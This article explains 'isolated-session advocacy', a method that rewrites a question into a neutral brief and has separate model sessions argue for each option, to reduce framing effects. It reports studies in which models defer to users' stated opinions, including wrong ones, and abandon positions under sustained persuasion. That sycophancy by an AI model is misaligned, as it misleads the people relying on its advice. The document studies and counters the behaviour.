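# Isolated-session advocacy as a defense against framing in AI-assisted decisions

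## How the wording of a question changes a model's answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give advice that depends partly on how a question is worded. Suppose a woman has a job offer in another city. She can ask "Should I take the job?" or "Should I turn the job down?" Her circumstances and options are the same either way, so a consistent model would answer yes to one question and no to the other. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, a comparison of models with human participants, found that most models leaned toward "no" in moral dilemmas whichever way the question was put. A model with that lean would tell her to stay if she asked the first question and to go if she asked the second. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, argues that the models' moral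 judgment does not shift. Even if that is right, a person acting on the answer still gets opposite advice depending on the wording.

Isolated-session advocacy is a procedure meant to keep the wording of a question from changing a model's answer. The user, or a model working for the user, first rewrites the question as a neutral statement of the facts, options and criteria. A model then argues for each option in a separate conversation, without access to the text of the others. A person or another model reads the cases and decides. The name describes the procedure and is not an established term.

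### The disease problem

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave the classic demonstration that wording can reverse people's choices in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs. One group of 152 read the programs' outcomes described as lives saved, while another group of 155 read them described as deaths.

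| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people live: 72% chose it | 1/3 chance that all 600 live, 2/3 chance that none do: 28% |
| Lives lost | 400 people die: 22% chose it | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do: 78% |

The two certain options are the same program, and the two gambles are the same as each other. On average, the gamble also saves 200 people. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

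Their explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which the wording sets, and that each further life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. When the outcomes are described as lives saved, saving 200 people feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so saving 200 for certain looks better than the gamble. When they are described as deaths, 400 deaths feel more than two thirds as bad as 600, so the gamble looks better. The full theory also gives probabilities their own weights.

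Tversky and Kahneman used "decision frame" to mean a person's conception of a decision problem, which they thought came partly from how the problem is formulated and partly from the person's norms and habits. With language models, it is more practical to look for the frame in the text. Here, a frame is the part of a question's wording or context that favors an answer without adding relevant information. A framing effect is a change in the answer when the same facts are worded differently.

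### What a session contains

A session is one conversation with a model, including all the text available to the model when it answers. Before the user types anything, this text usually includes the provider's standing instructions, called the system prompt, and may include notes about the user from earlier conversations. The conversation then adds the user's messages, any documents, and the model's own replies.

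The model uses all of this to compute probabilities for the next fragment of a word, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. A remark made ten messages ago is part of the input in the same way as the figures in the question, and no step in the process marks which sentences are evidence and which are just phrasing. Any ability a model has to tell them apart comes from training, and the experiments below suggest that this ability is inconsistent.

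### Numbers, opinions and lists of options

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave six models problems like the disease problem. Each problem put 600 people, hectares or machines, or $600,000, at risk, and offered a safe option that kept a third for certain and a gamble on keeping everything. They wrote each problem in both gain and loss wording and opened a new conversation for every run. All six models chose the safe option less often under loss wording, with drops ranging from 27 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 79 (Llama 4 Maverick). GPT-4.1 chose it every time when the text described what would be kept, and 38% of the time when it described what would be lost. The gap among the students in the 1981 study was 50 points.

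More information helped some of the models. GPT-4.1's gap fell to 4 points after it read four cards of further detail about the options, while GPT-4o-mini's was 66. But the cards mostly counted against the gamble, so they gave the models a second reason to choose the safe option.

These six models answered directly, without working through the problem first, and that seems to matter. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models and found two clusters. Conversational models were highly sensitive to gain and loss wording and to which option came first, while models trained for mathematical reasoning were largely unaffected by either. That resistance may not carry over to most personal decisions, which, unlike gambles with stated payoffs, have no expected value that a model can calculate. When *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026)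 asked for advice and allowed "uncertain" as an answer, the reasoning model GPT-5 changed its recommendation between gain and loss wording in a third of cases.

A question can also carry the asker's own view, as in "I'm leaning toward taking it, does that make sense?" Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the view the user has shown or implied. It overlaps with framing, but one can occur without the other. The disease problem gives no hint of what the asker wants, so a reversal there is a framing effect rather than sycophancy. Deleting "I'm leaning toward taking it" removes a cue for sycophancy but does not correct a lopsided description of the odds. The slant can be in the question itself or in a premise placed before it. *FramingQA* (2026), a set of test questions from law, medicine, finance and robotics, tests each separately and then both together.

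*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, October 2026) tested which ways of stating an opinion most sway a model's answer. The researchers put about 42,000 factual questions, each with one short, checkable answer, to 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A model received the question alone, with a correct opinion, or with an incorrect one. The researchers phrased the opinion in 21 ways along eight dimensions: the user's expertise, the user's confidence, the outside source of the claim, who has authority over whom, social pressure, whether the opinion is shared, what is at stake, and whether the user can still change course.

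All 14 models were most accurate when the prompt included a correct opinion and least accurate when it included an incorrect one. Averaged over topics, an incorrect opinion led models to get wrong about 20% of the questions they had answered correctly without it. The most damaging phrasing attributed the opinion to both the user and the model ("We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?"). When X was wrong, this phrasing cut accuracy by 0.29, to 0.28. Attributing the wrong answer to an expert in the field had the next largest effect, a drop of 0.16. The user's stated confidence also mattered, and answers changed least when the user admitted to being unsure. It made almost no difference whether the user claimed expertise, said they would grade the reply, or begged the model not to let them down. Within each of these dimensions, accuracy varied by at most 0.02.

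The "we" result is probably the least secure of these. The question asks what "we" think just after the previous sentence has stated it, so a model may be completing a scenario instead of deferring to the opinion. Seo and colleagues raise a similar doubt. The models also had to reply in a word or a phrase, with no room to reason. A correct opinion repaired about 53% of the answers that a model had got wrong without it. Opinions are therefore sometimes useful evidence, and removing them protects users who are mistaken but can make answers worse for those who are right.

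Arguments shift a model's answers in the same way as bare opinions. In *Echoes of Agreement*, Kaur (2025) gave four models political claims with an argument attached. The models tended to agree more when the argument supported the claim and less when it opposed it, although on a few subjects, such as pornography, their stance did not change.

The list of options in a question is a frame that the asker seldom notices. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, presented 15 models with 307 moral dilemmas, once with two options and once with four. The two added options were a compromise and a course of action that recast the conflict. The models chose one of the added options 41% of the time when people had written them and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had written them. Human participants chose them about 60% of the time in both cases. The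 two sets of additions belonged to different dilemmas, so authorship may not explain the whole difference. Even at the lower rate, the models often preferred an option that the original question had left out. The two-option version frames the choice by implying that there is nothing else to do, though the change in answers is not strictly a framing effect, because the new options add information.

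Removing an answer option can also change a model's answer, even if hardly anyone would pick that option. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a survey question about how important family is. Removing "not at all important" from the list might lower the percentage a model puts on "very important" from 84% to 75% and raise the percentage on "not very important" from 7% to 15%.

### Earlier turns and stored memory

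So far the frame has been in a single message, but most real conversations are longer, and each message and reply becomes part of the input for the next answer. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model a question, had it hold a discussion or read at length, and then asked the same question again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade it by supplying information, GPT-5 changed 72.7%. Stated positions changed mostly early in the conversation, while changes in the models' behavior, measured by the tools they chose for a task, kept growing as the conversation got longer.

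Reading texts without any debate had a smaller effect. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political questions after reading long texts by political and historical figures, and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% when it searched for material itself.

These percentages are not estimates for ordinary chats, because Geng and colleagues picked safety questions on which one model complied and the other refused, and ten rounds of determined opposition is more than most users supply. Some of the change may be a reasonable response to good arguments. But the debaters had to argue their sides regardless of the merits, and a model that gives up half its positions under those conditions is not a steady adviser.

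Human users have a similar effect. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), some of the 266 participants debated a controversial topic with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to oppose them. On a five-point scale, the model's position moved by 1.19 points on average, and by 1.48 when it had a profile of the person. The debaters' own positions moved by about 0.9 points, hardly more than the 0.75 in a control group that only read a statement. The researchers had assigned GPT-4o its starting position, so part of its movement may have been a return to its usual view.

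*Drift No More?* (2025) reports that drift levelled off in its long conversations, and that reminders of the goal reduced it. Starting a new session removes the earlier conversation, but a product that stores notes about its users can carry some of that context over. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a system that puts a paragraph about the user in the system prompt before the first question. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems across five models and found more sycophancy with them than when the model had the old conversations to read. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts notes from past chats. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links stored profiles to more agreement with the user, but found no increase from user context in GPT-5.1.

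### Telling a frame from noise

Models pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a model twice recommended a political party to each of 6,022 survey respondents, and the two recommendations matched in 85% of cases. The other 15% is same-frame noise, the share of cases in which the recommendation changes when someone repeats the identical question. The flip rate is the share in which it changes when only the frame changes. A flip rate of 15% in that test would not have been evidence of framing. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, however, opposite wordings disagreed 34.3% of the time, compared with 7.1% for repeats of one wording.

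Suppose a model choosing between two options recommends the first with probability p under one wording and q under another. The flip rate, or the probability that its answers to the two wordings differ, is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The noise, or the probability that two answers to the same wording differ, is 2p(1 − p) for the first wording and 2q(1 − q) for the second. The flip rate therefore exceeds the average noise by exactly (p − q)². If a frame raises the chance of a recommendation from 40% to 60%, the flip rate is 52% and the noise is 48%. A small experiment would miss that four-point difference, even though the frame has raised the chance of the recommendation by half.

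A model that answers the same prompt consistently can still change its answer when the wording changes. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, asked to select genes from a dataset, each returned identical lists when the prompt stayed the same. When two prompts differed in emphasis, Claude's lists still matched, but the overlap between Gemini's lists was 0.15, where 1 would be complete agreement.

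### Consistent and wrong

If a method reduces the flip rate to the level of the noise, the model's advice no longer depends on phrasing, but it may still be bad. For example, a model that told everyone to decline every job offer would have a flip rate of zero.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls this kind of error self-consistent, meaning that a model gives the same wrong answer in all of 15 repeated samples and in its default reply. Asking again is the easiest check a user has, but it will not expose such an error. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that more self-consistent models were more vulnerable to a set of known medical mistakes. The pattern held across models but not within any one model, so making a given model more consistent need not make it worse, but consistency is a poor guide to which model to trust.

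*FramingQA* tested nine open models and found that an accurate model can still change its answers when a question is reworded. If a model is right 90% of the time under each of two wordings but makes its mistakes on different questions, up to a fifth of its answers change with the wording.

Decision quality must therefore be measured separately, by how often decisions are right when someone can check the answer, and by how well they serve the decider's stated aims when nobody can. Nobody can check the answer for the woman with the job offer. If both of her questions got the same advice, that would show that the phrasing had stopped mattering, but not whether she should move.

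## Writing a question that does not suggest its answer

Suppose the manager of a clinic with three sites is thinking about replacing its patient records system, and types this to a model: "Our records system is painfully slow and I'm leaning toward the new supplier. 80% of their migrations finish on time. Switching is the right move, isn't it?" (A migration is the transfer of existing records into the new system.)

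The manager could open two sessions, tell one to argue for switching and the other for staying, and paste the same message into both. Neither advocate can see the other's text, but both start from the message's slant. They have the share of migrations that finish on time but not the share that finish late. They have no figures for the current system, so the advocate for staying has little evidence to use. Neither argues for trying the new system at one site first, because the message doesn't mention it. If both describe the supplier as reliable, a judge may mistake this for independent agreement when both copied it from the manager. Separating the sessions doesn't remove a slant from text that every advocate receives, so the manager has to rewrite the message before opening them.

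Every advocate receives the same neutral brief, which states the facts, options and criteria but not the user's preference. Writing one takes five steps: removing the preference, turning statements into questions, stating each probability with its complement, adding missing options (including doing nothing), and fixing the criteria before reading any argument. Researchers have tested the first three fairly directly, but the case for the last two rests more on reasoning than on experiments.

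### Removing the preference

Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, had a model rewrite a prompt to remove the user's opinion while keeping the question and the useful context. The model then answered from the rewritten version alone. In the 200 trivia prompts they used, the user hesitantly suggested a right answer, suggested a wrong one, or doubted the right one. Llama 2 answered 62.8% correctly with the opinions left in, 80.3% after the rewriting, and 82.0% when the same questions had never contained an opinion.

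This is one of the few tests of rewriting that measured whether answers were right, not only whether they stayed the same. But the average depends on the mix of user opinions tested, and two of the three kinds pointed away from the right answer. When the user suggested the right answer, the model did better than with no suggestion, and rewriting removed that gain.

Telling the model to ignore the preference is easier than removing it from the question, but it does not work reliably. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) tested an instruction not to be sycophantic on six models, using debate questions such as whether video games make children smarter. The instruction helped some models, made others worse, and helped least when the user sounded most certain.

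Such instructions can also do harm when they work. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared how often models adopted an answer suggested by the user with how often they adopted one from a source described as trustworthy. In half the cases, the suggestion was right and the model's first answer was wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer much less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did (21% against 78%), but it also adopted the trustworthy source's answer much less often (27% against 98%). Instructions against sycophancy lowered both rates, even though they mentioned only the user. A model under such an instruction may therefore pay less attention to good evidence as well. Deleting the user's opinion from the question avoids this problem, because the model no longer needs an instruction to resist it.

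Deleting an opinion from a question is safer than softening it, because a hedge doesn't reliably stop a model from agreeing. Bhalla and Gligorić generally found that models agreed more with users who sounded surer, which suggests that a hesitant user would get a more independent answer. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, found the reverse with different wording. He put 20 everyday decisions to 106 models and recorded how often they said yes. Of these models, 103 agreed more often with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" than with "Luna is the better choice, right?", by an average of 27 percentage points. Part of that gap may come from the meaning of "maybe", since a model can accept that either name might be better.

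Following a stated preference with a question does not cancel the preference's effect. When Parikh's user first announced a choice ("I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?"), agreement rose by 24 points over the plain question, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. The clinic manager's "I'm leaning toward" is milder, and Parikh tested that phrase on a smaller set of models. Of the 17 models in that set that resisted "right?", 15 agreed with a user who was leaning toward an option at least as often as with a user who had expressed no view.

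### Turning statements into questions

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran the most systematic test of this step. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) started from 40 yes/no questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. For each question, a model wrote ten statements that made the same claim or denied it. Two were bare statements, and the other eight said that either "I" or "the user" believed the statement or was convinced of it. With the original questions, this gave 440 prompts, and GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each one ten times. Two grader models scored every reply for sycophancy from 0 to 15, adding up marks for excessive agreement, flattery, avoiding disagreement, following the user's preference and seeking validation.

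Replies to questions scored close to zero on that scale, and replies to statements scored about 24 percentage points higher. Among the latter, replies to bare statements scored lowest, followed by replies to beliefs and then convictions. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, going from a bare statement to a belief added 0.86, while going from a belief to a conviction added only 0.10. Wording with "I" scored somewhat higher than wording with "the user", at 0.88 against 0.66.

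Questions score low partly because of how sycophancy is measured. A plain question contains no view for a reply to agree with too much, so much of the scoring scheme has little to detect. The comparison between remedies is more useful because all of them started from the same kinds of statement. The estimate was 1.13 without a remedy (lower means less sycophantic), 0.51 when the model was told to answer "without being sycophantic", 0.16 when it restated the input as a question before answering, and −0.55 when one model wrote the question and a second model answered it.

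In the last arrangement, the second model worked from the question rather than the original statement, which probably explains the extra improvement. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* summary for the public suggests that developers add a rewriting instruction to the system prompt, which would be the weaker, one-model version. Isolated-session advocacy can use the stronger version without adding a session, since each advocate already starts in a new one.

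Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped less than the plain instruction did, so a brief that says "The manager believes the new supplier is better" still has the problem. Dubois and colleagues did not test whether any of these changes improved the advice, and they warn that automatic rewriting could subtly change the user's meaning.

Their rewriting produced yes/no questions, which have a bias of their own. Parikh asked about both options in every decision, so a model that always picked exactly one would say yes half the time. The 106 models averaged 48% yes to "Is X the better choice?", 31% when the prompt first listed both options, and 71% to "Should I go with X?". None of these wordings hints at what the user wants. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested older models, found that turning a neutral choice between A and B into a yes/no question raised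 the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203% in English.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) shows why these tilts are hard to correct. A yes/no answer combines the model's verdict, the word "yes" or "no", and the position of that word in the list of permitted answers. Huang varied these separately in 1.35 million trials on ten models. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favored the word "no" and, less strongly, whichever answer came last. Reversing a yes/no question does not catch every bias. GPT-5.6 Luna, also with reasoning off, looked almost unbiased when Huang reversed the question and compared the answers, but it favored the affirmative verdict whatever words expressed it.

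Huang got steadier results by having the models state a decision in their own words and having a second model record which option they chose. Two recording models agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored, and the decisions tracked the same models' ratings on numerical scales. For the clinic, this means asking "Which option should the clinic choose, and why?" and letting the model answer in sentences.

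### Stating both sides of a probability

An open question with no opinion in it can still favor an option through the way it states a number. Zhang and colleagues tested gain and loss wording with 240 scenarios, 60 each from healthcare, finance, education/careers, and legal/consumer matters. In each scenario, someone is considering a single action, such as putting $8,000 of $20,000 in savings into a friend's startup. The researchers set the chance of a good outcome at 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. They gave either that figure or the chance that the good outcome would not happen, and changed nothing else. Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain.

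The flip rate was 32.4%, ranging from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Direct reversals between "yes" and "no" occurred in only 0.63% of comparisons, and all other changes were into or out of "uncertain". The most common change was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording, followed by "yes" to "uncertain". Loss wording tended to make the advice one step more cautious, usually without turning approval into rejection. This can still affect decisions, because a manager may sign a contract after a "yes" but put it off after an "uncertain".

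The models also rated the action as riskier under loss wording. The difference was largest at a 20% chance of success (0.54 points on a five-point scale) and smallest at 80% (0.11 points). The clinic manager's figure is therefore at the end of the range where this effect is weakest.

Zhang and colleagues then compared two remedies on three of the models, using 32 of the scenarios written in more conversational language. One remedy stated both probabilities in a single sentence. The other told the model to work out both probabilities itself and disregard whether the wording was positive or negative. The remedies were inspired by work including DeFrame, a method for making models less sensitive to framing.

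| What the models received | Recommendations that changed |
|---|---|
| One probability, in gain or loss wording | 34.2% |
| One probability, with the instruction to disregard the wording | 22.8% |
| Both probabilities | 6.7% |
| The identical question again, with one probability (same-frame noise) | 7.1% |

Stating both probabilities removed the framing effect, as far as this test could detect. This was nearly inevitable, because once the sentence gives both figures, the gain and loss versions of a scenario become the same text, and any remaining disagreement is noise. That makes the remedy dependable. The instruction did worse because the models still had two different texts to respond to. However, the test can't show whether the combined sentence is itself slanted, because the favorable outcome always came first. The advice might have been different in the reverse order.

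The researchers did not measure whether any of the advice was correct. Most of their scenarios do not specify the person's aims or a right answer to check the advice against.

The complement must describe the same event as the original figure. If 80% of the supplier's migrations finish on time, then 20% finish late, and writing "20% fail" would replace one slant with another. If there are more than two outcomes, the brief needs to list them all. Giving the number of cases also helps, since four migrations out of five and 400 out of 500 are both 80%.

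### Adding options and fixing the criteria

No advocate will argue for an option that is missing from the brief. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) separates finding candidates from choosing among them, because a suitable product can be missed at either step. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes preferred a product favored by an online community to their own first recommendation when they compared the two. A model can evidently recognize a better option that it failed to suggest, so it makes sense to spend a little time listing candidates before the advocates begin. The paper also gives reason not to expect too much from a tidy brief, since giving the models a list of the user's facts did not bring their recommendations closer to the community's.

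New options can also slant a question. In tests by Choi and colleagues, models chose added options about twice as often when GPT-5 had written them as when people had. Authorship may not be the reason, but it seems prudent to describe every option in the same style and at about the same length, especially if a model proposed one of them.

Doing nothing belongs on the list because it is always available and people rarely describe it. Models may also favor it more than they should. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* reports that models usually endorsed inaction over action in moral dilemmas, and did so more strongly than a representative sample of Americans. Listing the status quo does not remove that tendency, but it ensures that the option is described, with drawbacks that the other advocates can attack.

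The last step is to write down the criteria, in order of importance, before reading any of the cases. Otherwise the reader may judge all of them by criteria taken from the best-written one. For example, a manager who has just read an eloquent argument that a pilot is easy to reverse may conclude that reversibility mattered most all along.

The question also needs to state criteria because a model without them uses its own. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models two medical cases and asked them to rate how aggressive their recommended treatment was, from 1 to 5. When the patient had stated no preferences, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. When Basu added a preference, such as putting quality of life ahead of length of life, every response acknowledged it, but the ratings moved by only about 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. Stating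 the criteria therefore does not guarantee that a model will use them. Basu also had GPT-5.2 score each treatment against several criteria before recommending one. Its ratings moved in the expected direction in five of eight conditions with the scoring and in four without it. The study used only two cases and ran each condition once, so these figures justify little more than checking how a model uses the criteria.

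### The clinic's brief

After the five steps, the manager's message might look like this:

| Part of the brief | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Which option should the clinic choose for its patient records over the next year, and why? |
| Facts | The clinic has three sites, which share one records system. A patient's file takes about 20 seconds to open. The new supplier reports that 80% of its migrations finish on time and 20% finish late. |
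| Unknown | How many migrations the supplier's figure covers. How late the late ones ran. How often the current system goes down. |
| Options | Stay: keep the current system for another year. Switch: move all three sites to the new supplier. Pilot: move one site to the new supplier, then decide about the other two. |
| Criteria, most important first | Uninterrupted access to patient records. Staff time. Cost over three years. Ease of going back. |

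The rewritten question replaces "painfully slow" with a measurement, which the advocate for switching can still use and the advocate for staying can put in context. It also includes the remaining 20% alongside the 80%, and the source of the figure. It lists the unknowns because the original message gave a number for the new supplier but none for the current system, and an advocate without that list might guess the missing number without saying so. The options have names instead of letters because some of Huang's models favored an answer because of its label.

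A model can write the first draft, as long as it works in a separate session and the advocates never receive the original message. The manager should then compare the draft with that message. Weston and Sukhbaatar note that the model that answers loses anything the rewriting wrongly removes, and only the manager is likely to notice that a relevant deadline is missing. To check for leftover slant, the manager can show the brief to a colleague and ask which option its author prefers. If colleagues keep guessing correctly, the brief still reveals the preference. Users can also measure flips on their own questions.

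### When a preference is information

The brief leaves out the manager's leaning but may include the reasons for it. If the manager oversaw a successful migration by this supplier in a previous job, that is some evidence, and the brief can include it: "The manager has overseen one migration by this supplier, which finished on time." An advocate for staying can then point out that one migration is very few, which is more useful than arguing with a feeling.

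Such facts need accurate attribution. Shapira and colleagues asked four models questions, each with a claim supporting a wrong answer, and varied the claim's source. The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work. So if the manager replaces "I prefer the new supplier" with "Our IT consultant recommends the new supplier", the advocates may favor that supplier more strongly than before. The brief should include the consultant's reasons but omit the bare recommendation.

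Some preferences are part of what makes an option good. The woman with a job offer in another city may want to live near her parents. If she leaves that out of her brief, the advocates will argue about what would suit someone without that preference. A workable test is whether a sentence would still matter if she had not yet leaned either way. This test keeps "I want to live near my parents" among the criteria and removes "I'm leaning toward taking it." When a decision is almost entirely a matter of taste, such as naming a cat, the test leaves advocates almost nothing to argue about, and the procedure isn't worth the trouble.

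A preference is harder to handle when it affects the outcome. If the staff at two sites dislike the current system, they may put more effort into learning a new one, which could affect whether a migration succeeds. The brief can report how many of them asked for a change and leave the advocates to argue over what that implies.

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, question whether removing framing effects is desirable. In their example, a physician presents a treatment positively or negatively depending on the alternatives medicine can offer. The frame then conveys some of the physician's knowledge, which is lost if a rewrite removes the frame. This is a fair objection to automatic rewriting. A person writing a brief can instead state the comparison with the alternatives outright, which is better than keeping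 the frame because an opposing advocate can then challenge it.

Their other argument is harder to answer. Correcting a bias requires deciding what the corrected answer should look like, so the result is never free of values. The clinic's brief is neutral only in that it does not tell the advocates which option the manager wants. Its criteria still favor some options over others. For example, counting cost over three years instead of one probably helps the new supplier, because the moving costs come at the start and any savings come later.

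## Giving each option its own advocate in its own session

Once the brief is finished, the manager gives each of the three options an advocate, a model session told to make the best honest case for that option.

The brief has to be worked on before this step, as *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates. In the study, 82 models answered a voting problem in which individual and group interests conflict. Each model answered 20 times under each of two logically equivalent wordings, with no communication between runs. The models chose one option 4.3% of the time under the first wording and 68.8% under the second.

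### Running the advocates

1. Open one new session per option, with memory and custom instructions switched off.
2. Paste the same instructions and the same brief into each session, changing only the name of the assigned option.
3. Set the same word limit and the same rules of evidence for every advocate.
4. Collect the cases without replying to any of them.
5. Check every fact in every case, and strike out those with no source, before anyone judges.

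Memory has to be off because the product may add saved notes about the user to a new session. If one of those notes mentions the user's plan to change suppliers, every advocate may receive it, even if the manager has carefully cleaned the brief. In a 2026 post on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, Avi Staiman and Hong Zhou suggest ChatGPT's "temporary chat" as one way to start a conversation without these notes.

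For the clinic, the instructions to the first advocate could read:

> You are the advocate for STAY, one of the options in the brief below. Write the strongest honest case for choosing it, in at most 100 words, taking the criteria in the order given. Use only facts from the brief, and label anything else as an assumption. Do not recommend another option. Then add two sentences, one naming the weakest point of your case and one describing a finding that would defeat it.

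The other two advocates get the same text with SWITCH or PILOT in place of STAY. The word "honest" is there because an advocate told only to win has no reason to avoid a convenient falsehood. The last two sentences make the advocate disclose what a one-sided case would normally leave out. They come after the argument so that it doesn't turn into a list of reservations.

Three cases written to these rules might look like this. They are illustrations, not the output of a model.

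> STAY is the only option that moves no records, and uninterrupted access to records is the first criterion. The supplier itself reports that one migration in five finishes late, and the brief doesn't include the length of the delays. Files take about 20 seconds to open, but I assume staff have learned to work around that. Waiting a year also leaves both other options open. The weakest point is that nobody has said how often the current system goes down. A log showing frequent failures would defeat this case.

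> The case for SWITCH starts with the roughly 20 seconds it takes to open a file. Assuming the three sites together open 300 files a day, that adds up to 100 minutes of waiting. The supplier finishes four in five migrations on time. Moving every site together means only one disruption and puts all the records back in one system. The weakest point is that nothing in the brief shows the new system is faster. A timed demonstration of the new system with similar delays would defeat this case.

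> PILOT moves only one site, so it puts one site's access to records at risk instead of three. It would also show whether the new system is faster and how the supplier handles a real migration, which the clinic cannot learn from the brief. If the trial goes badly, the clinic has only one site to move back. The weakest point is that the sites now share a system, so a patient who visits the pilot site and another site could have two sets of records. This case fails if the two systems cannot exchange records.

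The admissions are probably the most useful part. In the original message, the manager assumed that the new system was faster and didn't mention the problem of splitting a shared system. The supplier could settle both points in a phone call. If the answers change the facts, the manager should update the brief and open three new sessions. Asking only the affected advocate to revise would give its option a second attempt that the others didn't get.

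### Models, options, draws and searches

The advocates should all be the same model, because a better writer can win with a worse option. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, had four models argue each side of 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed. Each model wrote five arguments for each side from the facts alone, and five more with a summary of the arguments made in the case. They then drew pairs of opposing arguments by different models, randomly assigning the models to sides, and showed the pairs to 20 models acting as judges.

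If the judges had responded only to the merits, each advocate would have won about half the time. The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. The gap was usually widest between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o and narrowest between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so using two models of similar strength as advocates would distort the result less. But a user seldom knows in advance which models are equally persuasive on a particular subject.

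Copies of one model may share the same blind spots, which is a reasonable argument for using different models. A user who worries about this can have two models each write all three cases. That takes six sessions instead of three, but no option gets an advantage from being assigned to the model that writes better.

Each serious option needs its own advocate, even when there are more than two. If the clinic had one session argue for switching and another against it, the second could win by attacking the supplier without defending 20-second waits. Ten cases are manageable at 100 words each but not at 500, so the user may have to use the criteria to shorten a long list first. Options that are nearly the same should share an advocate. If piloting at the north site and piloting at the south site had separate advocates, the judge would read the argument for piloting twice and the others once.

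One case per option is enough for most everyday decisions. Because a model's output is partly random, a second case may contain an argument that the first missed, and three cases per option seem worthwhile when a lot is at stake. The user should choose the number beforehand and use the same number for each option. Suppose two options are equally good and the quality of a case varies only by luck. If the user generates n cases for one option and keeps the best, but generates only one for the other, the first option has the better case with probability n/(n + 1), or 75% when n is 3. Someone who keeps pressing "regenerate" until the favored option sounds right gives it this kind of advantage, perhaps without noticing.

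Whether to allow web search is the hardest of these choices. Advocates that can search may find the supplier's record at other clinics, which the brief doesn't contain. However, Staiman and Zhou warn in The Scholarly Kitchen that an AI agent can word its searches to suit the user's framing, rank agreeable sources first, and miss work that uses unfamiliar terms. An advocate is told to argue for one option, so its searches will favor that option. This is acceptable if every option has an advocate searching for it and a person checks what the advocates find.

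Unequal searching is worse, so each advocate should get the same number of searches. In *Information Gatekeepers*, Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey modeled two adversaries who pay to gather public evidence to sway a decision maker. When evidence becomes more expensive for one of them, that side gathers less and the other gathers more. People in their laboratory test behaved much as the theory predicted. Isolated advocates can't react to each other this way, but an advocate with two searches will still usually find less than one with ten.

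A fixed set of facts is the better starting point for the clinic because the manager can check every case against one page. If the cases show that an important fact is missing, the manager can look it up, or ask a session with no assigned option to do so, and add it to the page for every advocate.

### Versions already in use

People who work with these models have arrived at similar procedures on their own. The simplest is the "X-Not-X-Synthesis", from *Two prompting strategies to help deal with LLMs' tendency to agree* (2025) in Bits and Bobs, Alex Komoroske's weekly notes. The pattern first appeared in the October 6, 2025 issue, which Komoroske published as a Google Doc.

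Someone who believes X and doesn't want the model simply to agree can open one session with "X. Is that true?" and another with "Not X. Is that true?", asking each for research and for pros and cons. A final session receives both reports and writes a synthesis about the correct answer.

Neither of the first two sessions is told to advocate anything. The pattern relies on the model's tendency to agree with the user to produce two opposed reports, whereas isolated-session advocacy removes the user's opinion and assigns the sides openly. The pattern is quick, and it can be informative even when the reports agree, because the opposite opening claims probably didn't determine a conclusion that both sessions reached. But the two slants cancel only if the model agrees equally readily with X and with not-X, and the biases toward "yes" and "no" that Huang and Parikh measured make that doubtful. "Not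 X" also describes an option poorly. For example, "The clinic should not switch" covers staying, piloting and hiring a different supplier. The pattern therefore suits a factual claim better than a choice among several plans.

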